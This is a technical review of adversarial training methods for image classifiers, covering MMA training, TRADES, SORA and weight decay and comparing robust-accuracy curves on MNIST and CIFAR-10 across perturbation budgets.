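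The network grown to 0.45 is good evidence about the cause of the drop. It has the same architecture and training data as the network grown to 0.3, and its clean accuracy is only 0.2 points lower. It is more accurate at a test budget of 0.3, and at 0.4 it scores 87.28 percent while the other network scores zero. Good accuracy at smaller budgets therefore doesn't require the collapse between 0.3 and 0.4. An MNIST network can have much larger margins than training at 0.3 produces.

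A pixel threshold of 0.35 would start to fail before the perturbation reached 0.4, so the networks trained up to budgets of 0.4 and 0.45 have presumably learned higher thresholds or some other defence. Nobody has reported their first-layer filters, which would show what they learned.

None of these tests went past 0.4. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image grey, so accuracy is at most 11.35 percent. The network whose training budget was grown to 0.45 must therefore lose at least 76 points between 0.4 and 0.5, an average of 7.6 points per 0.01. The network whose budget was grown to 0.3 loses 9 points per 0.01 between 0.3 and 0.4 (own calculation). On MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, training can move the drop, but any network that keeps high accuracy up to 0.4 must lose it steeply by 0.5, whatever the training method.

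### How MMA training enlarges each margin

Gradual growth still uses one ε for all images at any moment. MMA training instead sets the perturbation size for each image at that image's current margin. Ding and colleagues wrote its goal as

min over θ of Σ max(0, d_max − d(x, y)) + β Σ J(x, y)

The left-hand sum covers the images the network classifies correctly, and d is each image's margin. An image adds to this sum only while its margin is below a chosen limit, d_max. The right-hand sum covers the misclassified images, which have no margin to enlarge, so J is an ordinary classification loss on the unperturbed image. The constant β balances the two sums.

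It is difficult to compute how the margin changes with the weights, because finding the margin requires a search for the shortest successful perturbation, δ*. Before a training step, the logit margin is zero at x + δ* and positive at every shorter perturbation. If a small step raises the logit margin at x + δ*, that perturbation no longer succeeds. If it was also the only one of its length to reach the boundary, the attacker now needs a longer one, so the margin has grown. Ding and colleagues proved this for smooth losses, where the weight gradients of the margin and of the logit margin at x + δ* point in the same direction, and under weaker conditions for ReLU networks.

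Suppose an image has a logit margin of 2 that falls by 20 per unit of perturbation, so its distance to the decision boundary is 0.1. A step of MMA training perturbs the image by that distance. If the step raises the logit margin there from 0 to 0.5 and the slope stays the same, the distance grows to 0.125 (own calculation). A step at a fixed budget of 0.3 could instead halve the original distance.

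In practice the logit margin gives unstable gradients, because the highest-scoring wrong class can change from one step to the next. Ding and colleagues replaced it with a soft version that uses all the wrong classes:

soft logit margin = f_y(x) − log Σ exp(f_j(x)), summed over the wrong classes j

The soft version is never larger than the real logit margin, and with ten classes the difference is at most log 9, or about 2.2. It therefore reaches zero at or inside the true boundary, and training enlarges a lower bound on the margin.

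The gradient of cross-entropy points in the same direction as that of the soft logit margin loss, so MMA training can use cross-entropy for the weight update. At the soft boundary, the correct class has a probability of exactly one half, so the cross-entropy gradient is 0.5 times the margin loss gradient for every image (own calculation). In training at a fixed ε, this factor shrinks towards zero once an image is comfortably robust. MMA training keeps it at 0.5 until the image's margin reaches d_max, then drops the perturbed image from the update.

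For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It separates the images that the network currently classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, it runs PGD with a size limit equal to the margin it estimated in the previous epoch.
3. It keeps the direction of the resulting perturbation and adjusts the length by bisection until the soft logit margin is zero. If PGD succeeded, it searches shorter lengths, and if PGD failed, longer ones up to 1.05 times d_max.
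4. It stores this length as the new estimate of the margin, and adds the perturbed image to the training batch if the length is below d_max.
5. It updates the weights on the perturbed images together with the unperturbed ones.

The search can overestimate a margin because it follows only the direction that PGD found. This became a problem when Ding and colleagues trained only on perturbed versions of correctly classified images and unperturbed misclassified ones. The loss became very flat around each image, and PGD had trouble finding δ*. They therefore added an ordinary loss on all the unperturbed images, giving it a weight of one third and the MMA loss two thirds.

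With d_max at 32/255, adding a loss on unperturbed images lowered clean accuracy from 86.11 to 84.36 percent and raised average robust accuracy over the eight non-zero test budgets from 21.14 to 22.51 percent. Such a loss would normally favour clean accuracy. Ding and colleagues explain that it makes the surface around each image steeper, which gives PGD a clearer gradient and so produces stronger attacks during training.

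### What MMA training does to the curve

The next table compares networks on CIFAR-10, with test budgets in units of 1/255. The last column is the area under the curve up to 32/255, calculated for this report.

| Training (ℓ∞) | ε = 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 4.69 | 8.1 |
| Fixed at 12 | 77.86 | 63.88 | 48.22 | 32.13 | 18.67 | 9.48 | 8.7 |
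| MMA, limit 32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 10.16 | 8.9 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 8.34 | 9.3 |

At test budgets of 8/255 and above, the MMA network is about as robust as the one trained at a fixed 12/255, but its clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher. Compared with the network trained at 8/255, it is 3 points less accurate at a test budget of 4/255 and almost 7 points more accurate at 16/255. Its accuracy also falls more evenly as the test budget grows. The network trained at 8/255 loses the most accuracy between 4/255 and 8/255, whereas the MMA network loses the most in the first step, 19.5 points, and a little less in each later step (own calculation).

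The first MMA network's lead over the fixed-budget network at 8/255 is too small to mean much. A second MMA network, which differed only in its random seed, scored 45.95 percent there, slightly below the fixed-budget network. It scored 18.24 percent at 16/255, so the gain at larger test budgets appeared with both seeds.

The amount of flattening depends heavily on the attack. The MMA network scores 30.01 percent at 16/255 under white-box attacks alone, and adding transfer attacks lowers this to 18.91 percent. For the network trained at a fixed 8/255, adding them lowers accuracy only from 12.37 to 12.33 percent. Without transfer attacks, the measured gain from MMA at 16/255 would be 17.6 points instead of 6.6 (own calculation).

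The added clean loss reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At 8/255, transfer attacks lower the MMA network's accuracy by 3.0 points with the added loss and by 7.4 points without it. Ding and colleagues argue that uninformative gradients don't cause the gap, because SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs, found no successful perturbations that PGD had missed on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. This check is small and doesn't cover the larger budgets, where the gap is widest. Since perturbations made for other networks fool so many images that direct attacks missed, stronger attacks would probably lower the MMA curve further.

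### The limit d_max can act as a training budget

On MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, MMA training with a limit of 0.45 does slightly worse than training with a common budget that grows to 0.45. Ding and colleagues suggest that the task is so easy that images don't need individual budgets. They didn't test either network against attacks larger than 0.4, so the high accuracy at 0.4 isn't evidence of a gentler decline, which the grey-image limit rules out anyway.

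The ℓ2 results on MNIST are more informative because they include test budgets on both sides of d_max. With d_max at 2.0, robust accuracy is 95.59 percent at a test budget of 1.0, 68.37 percent at 2.0 and 6.03 percent at 3.0. The 62-point drop just past d_max is 2.3 times the 27-point drop just before it, compared with 2.6 times for ordinary adversarial training at a fixed budget of 2.0 (own calculation). Accuracy therefore starts falling faster at d_max under MMA training by nearly the same factor as it does at the training budget under ordinary training. Raising d_max to 4.0 increases accuracy at a test budget of 3.0 to 39.34 percent.

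Quartiles of the Carlini-Wagner margin estimates show which images benefit from a higher limit.

| Training on MNIST (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.0 | 1.19 | 1.57 | 1.95 |
| Fixed at 3.0 | 96.8 | 1.79 | 2.76 | 3.39 |
| MMA, limit 2.0 | 99.3 | 1.81 | 2.22 | 2.58 |
| MMA, limit 4.0 | 98.5 | 1.86 | 2.72 | 3.52 |
| MMA, limit 6.0 | 97.7 | 1.84 | 2.72 | 3.61 |

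MMA training with a limit of 2.0 raises all three margin quartiles by 0.62 to 0.65 compared with the standard network (own calculation). Raising the limit to 4.0 increases the upper quartile by almost another unit but leaves the lower quartile nearly unchanged. Raising it to 6.0 changes little. So the limit restricts the images that could have larger margins. Once the limit is higher than those images can reach, the network, the data or the search for δ* restricts their margins instead.

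The margins on test images weaken the claim that MMA training, unlike training at a fixed budget, keeps improving robustness on hard images. MMA training does keep those images in the update, and fewer training images end up with margins near zero. But on test images, the lower quartile of margins barely changes when the limit, d_max, is raised. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 0.32 to 0.21 as d_max rises from 1.0 to 3.0.

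A well-chosen fixed budget can produce nearly the same margins as MMA training. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, training at a fixed budget of 1.0 gives margin quartiles of 0.30, 0.91 and 1.62, with 83.8 percent clean accuracy. MMA training with a limit of 2.0 gives 0.26, 0.92 and 1.62, with 84.2 percent. There, MMA training has the practical advantage of not requiring a search for the right budget. With ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, MMA training keeps clean accuracy above 84 percent with a limit of 32/255, which is far beyond what the network can achieve, whereas fixed training at that budget fails completely.

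Ding and colleagues also tested another group's published networks, which were trained on the shortest perturbations found by an attack called DDN. This training caps the perturbation size and uses the unperturbed image if the attack finds nothing. The MNIST network scored 77.65 percent at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 and 25.44 percent at 3.0, a steep decline but less steep than with MMA training at a limit of 2.0. The DDN networks are larger, which may explain part of the difference.

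### TRADES raises the curve and keeps the cliff

TRADES changes the loss but keeps the same training budget. It adds a penalty for changed predictions to the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after the attack.

A TRADES network trained at 0.3 has the highest accuracy in the MNIST table at every test budget up to 0.3, but its accuracy then falls from 94.11 percent at 0.3 to 0.05 percent at 0.4, the largest one-step drop in the table. The sharp drop therefore doesn't depend on training with the cross-entropy of the perturbed images. Like ordinary adversarial training, TRADES uses only perturbations up to ε, so its penalty on changes within that range doesn't prevent a sudden change just past ε.

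On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network's robust accuracy is almost 6 points higher than the MMA network's at 8/255 but less than 1 point lower at 16/255. Ding and colleagues say that TRADES sacrifices robustness to larger attacks. However, TRADES does better than ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 at nearly every test budget, and it has the largest average margin in the CIFAR-10 table. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training one themselves.

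### One-step training and large budgets

PGD training is slow because each weight update needs several attack steps. FGSM training needs only one, but it can fail suddenly, often within a single epoch. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (*SORA*, 2026) examined how adversarially trained networks respond to perturbations of different sizes. The table shows the percent accuracy of 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks, all trained at 8/255.

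| Training | Attack | ε = 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.17 | 91.33 | 58.07 | 49.33 | 41.18 |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| SORA | PGD | 68.97 | 62.72 | 43.97 | 28.45 | 14.17 |
| PGD, 10 steps | PGD | 70.50 | 63.10 | 45.94 | 30.32 | 16.96 |
| TRADES | PGD | 69.05 | 61.16 | 45.87 | 32.59 | 20.05 |

The FGSM-trained network is far more accurate against FGSM at 5/255 than at 3/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, but FGSM tests only one point per image at each budget, and this network has learned to classify some of those points correctly while misclassifying others closer to the original image.

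Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. They trace it to perturbations that are all the same, fairly large size and vary little in direction, so the network can lower its loss in a few narrow regions instead of throughout the allowed range. A larger training budget moves the peak in FGSM accuracy to larger perturbations. Epsilon overfitting differs from the sharp drop past the training budget. A network with epsilon overfitting is already vulnerable inside the budget, whereas the MNIST networks trained with PGD are robust there and fail outside it.

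Their own method, SORA, varies the size of the training perturbations. It adds random noise to each image and then takes one step along the sign of the gradient, with a separate random step size for each pixel value, between zero and a maximum α*:

α* = α₀ / (1 − p·g′ / ‖g‖₁), but at most 2ε

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the noisy image, p is the sign of g, and g′ is the gradient after the step. If the loss is almost linear, g′ stays close to g, the fraction p·g′/‖g‖₁ is close to one, and α* reaches its upper limit. If the gradient changes a lot, one long step could overshoot the worst perturbation, so α* shrinks. SORA gets g′ from the weight update it has to compute anyway, and uses an average over recent batches to set α* for the next batch. The maximum therefore adapts to the network's state but, unlike in MMA training, doesn't match each image's own margin.

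One-step methods differ more clearly at large training budgets. The following table, from Teymourian and colleagues, gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 10 steps of PGD for CIFAR-10 models trained at different budgets. The attack evidently uses the same budget as training. N-FGSM adds extra noise before its step, ATAS adapts the step size to the gradient, and MultiGrad changes only pixels whose gradient has the same sign from several starting points.

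| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 87.56 / 66.49 | 80.62 / 43.33 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

These failures look different from the failure of PGD training at 24/255. MultiGrad at 16/255 still classifies 75 percent of unperturbed images correctly but has no robustness, whereas the PGD network no longer distinguishes between images. SORA and N-FGSM avoid both problems at 16/255, but their clean accuracy still falls with the larger budget, as it does in PGD training.

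The working methods' 2026 curves also provide a check on the older CIFAR-10 results. The network trained with 10 steps of PGD loses 4.3 points per 1/255 between 5/255 and 9/255, and 3.9 points per 1/255 between 9/255 and 13/255. The figures are 3.8 and 3.3 for TRADES, and 4.7 and 3.9 for SORA (own calculation). None of the three falls faster past the training budget. SORA's curve looks much like the others even though its noise and step together can change a pixel value in the training images by up to 24/255 (own calculation), well beyond 8/255.

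PGD may overstate the robust accuracy of all these networks. On PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images, SORA scored about 45 percent under 10 steps of PGD but 35.54 percent under AutoAttack. The slopes on CIFAR-10 agree with those Ding and colleagues found using much heavier attacks, so the finding that accuracy does not drop sharply there is more reliable than the exact accuracies.

### Weight decay

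Galloway and colleagues wanted accuracy to decline slowly and predictably as perturbations grow, and argued that weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, does this better than adversarial training. In their formula, adversarial training subtracts ε from each example's distance to the decision boundary, whereas weight decay reduces ‖w‖₂, which multiplies that distance.

With a smaller factor, more images influence the boundary. Without adversarial training, an image at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary has a logit margin of 5 if ‖w‖₂ is 10, and its influence on the next step is 0.007. If ‖w‖₂ is 1, the margin is 0.5 and the influence is 0.38 (own calculation). With strong weight decay, the boundary therefore depends on all the images instead of mainly on the closest ones. For the threes and sevens of MNIST, the weights end up close to the average three minus the average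 seven.

Galloway and colleagues tested this on logistic regression with ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.25. FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation for a linear model, so weak attacks can't distort the comparison. An earlier model without either defence had 1 percent accuracy under attack. Weight decay raised this to 41 percent, and adversarial training with the same budget as the attack raised it to 71 percent. Both defended models had about 96 percent clean accuracy.

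Weight decay did better than adversarial training across different kinds of attack. Setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to white made the adversarially trained model useless, while the model with weight decay declined slowly under both this attack and FGSM. This supports using weight decay when the type of perturbation is unknown, but it doesn't show that weight decay would flatten the ℓ∞ drop of a deep MNIST network without losing most of the network's robustness at 0.3.

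Adversarial training failed at 0.5 in the same experiment. The grey-image limit applies there too, so no model could have succeeded, though Galloway and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's limited capacity. Ding and colleagues also trained networks up to 0.45, which, at least on MNIST, contradicts the broader claim that adversarial training works only for small perturbations.

### When the perturbation changes the right answer

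Training at a large budget assumes that the original label is still correct after the perturbation. Galloway and colleagues point out that if the decision boundary is nearly perfect and ε is larger than an image's distance from it, the perturbed image really belongs to the other class. Training then teaches the network the wrong label.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain, Sriramanan and colleagues (2022) address this problem for perturbations that people can see. Only some of these perturbations change what a person (the "oracle") would say the image shows. Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, tries to align the network's predictions with the oracle's. They report the best results of the time at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and better results at 8/255 than ordinary PGD training, TRADES and AWP, which perturbs the weights as well as the images.

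Better accuracy at both budgets raises the curve but doesn't necessarily flatten it. It also suggests that some of the accuracy lost by training at 16/255 is avoidable, because it comes from how the method handles heavily perturbed images rather than from the images themselves.

Confidence-calibrated training makes the network less confident as the perturbation grows, so that a confidence threshold can reject heavily perturbed images, including some beyond the training budget. Rejection can greatly reduce the number of wrong labels past the training budget without moving the drop in robust accuracy. For example, suppose a network at a test budget of 0.4 classifies no attacked images correctly but rejects 90 percent of them. Its robust accuracy, as defined for all the curves above, is zero, but it returns a wrong label for only 10 percent of the images.
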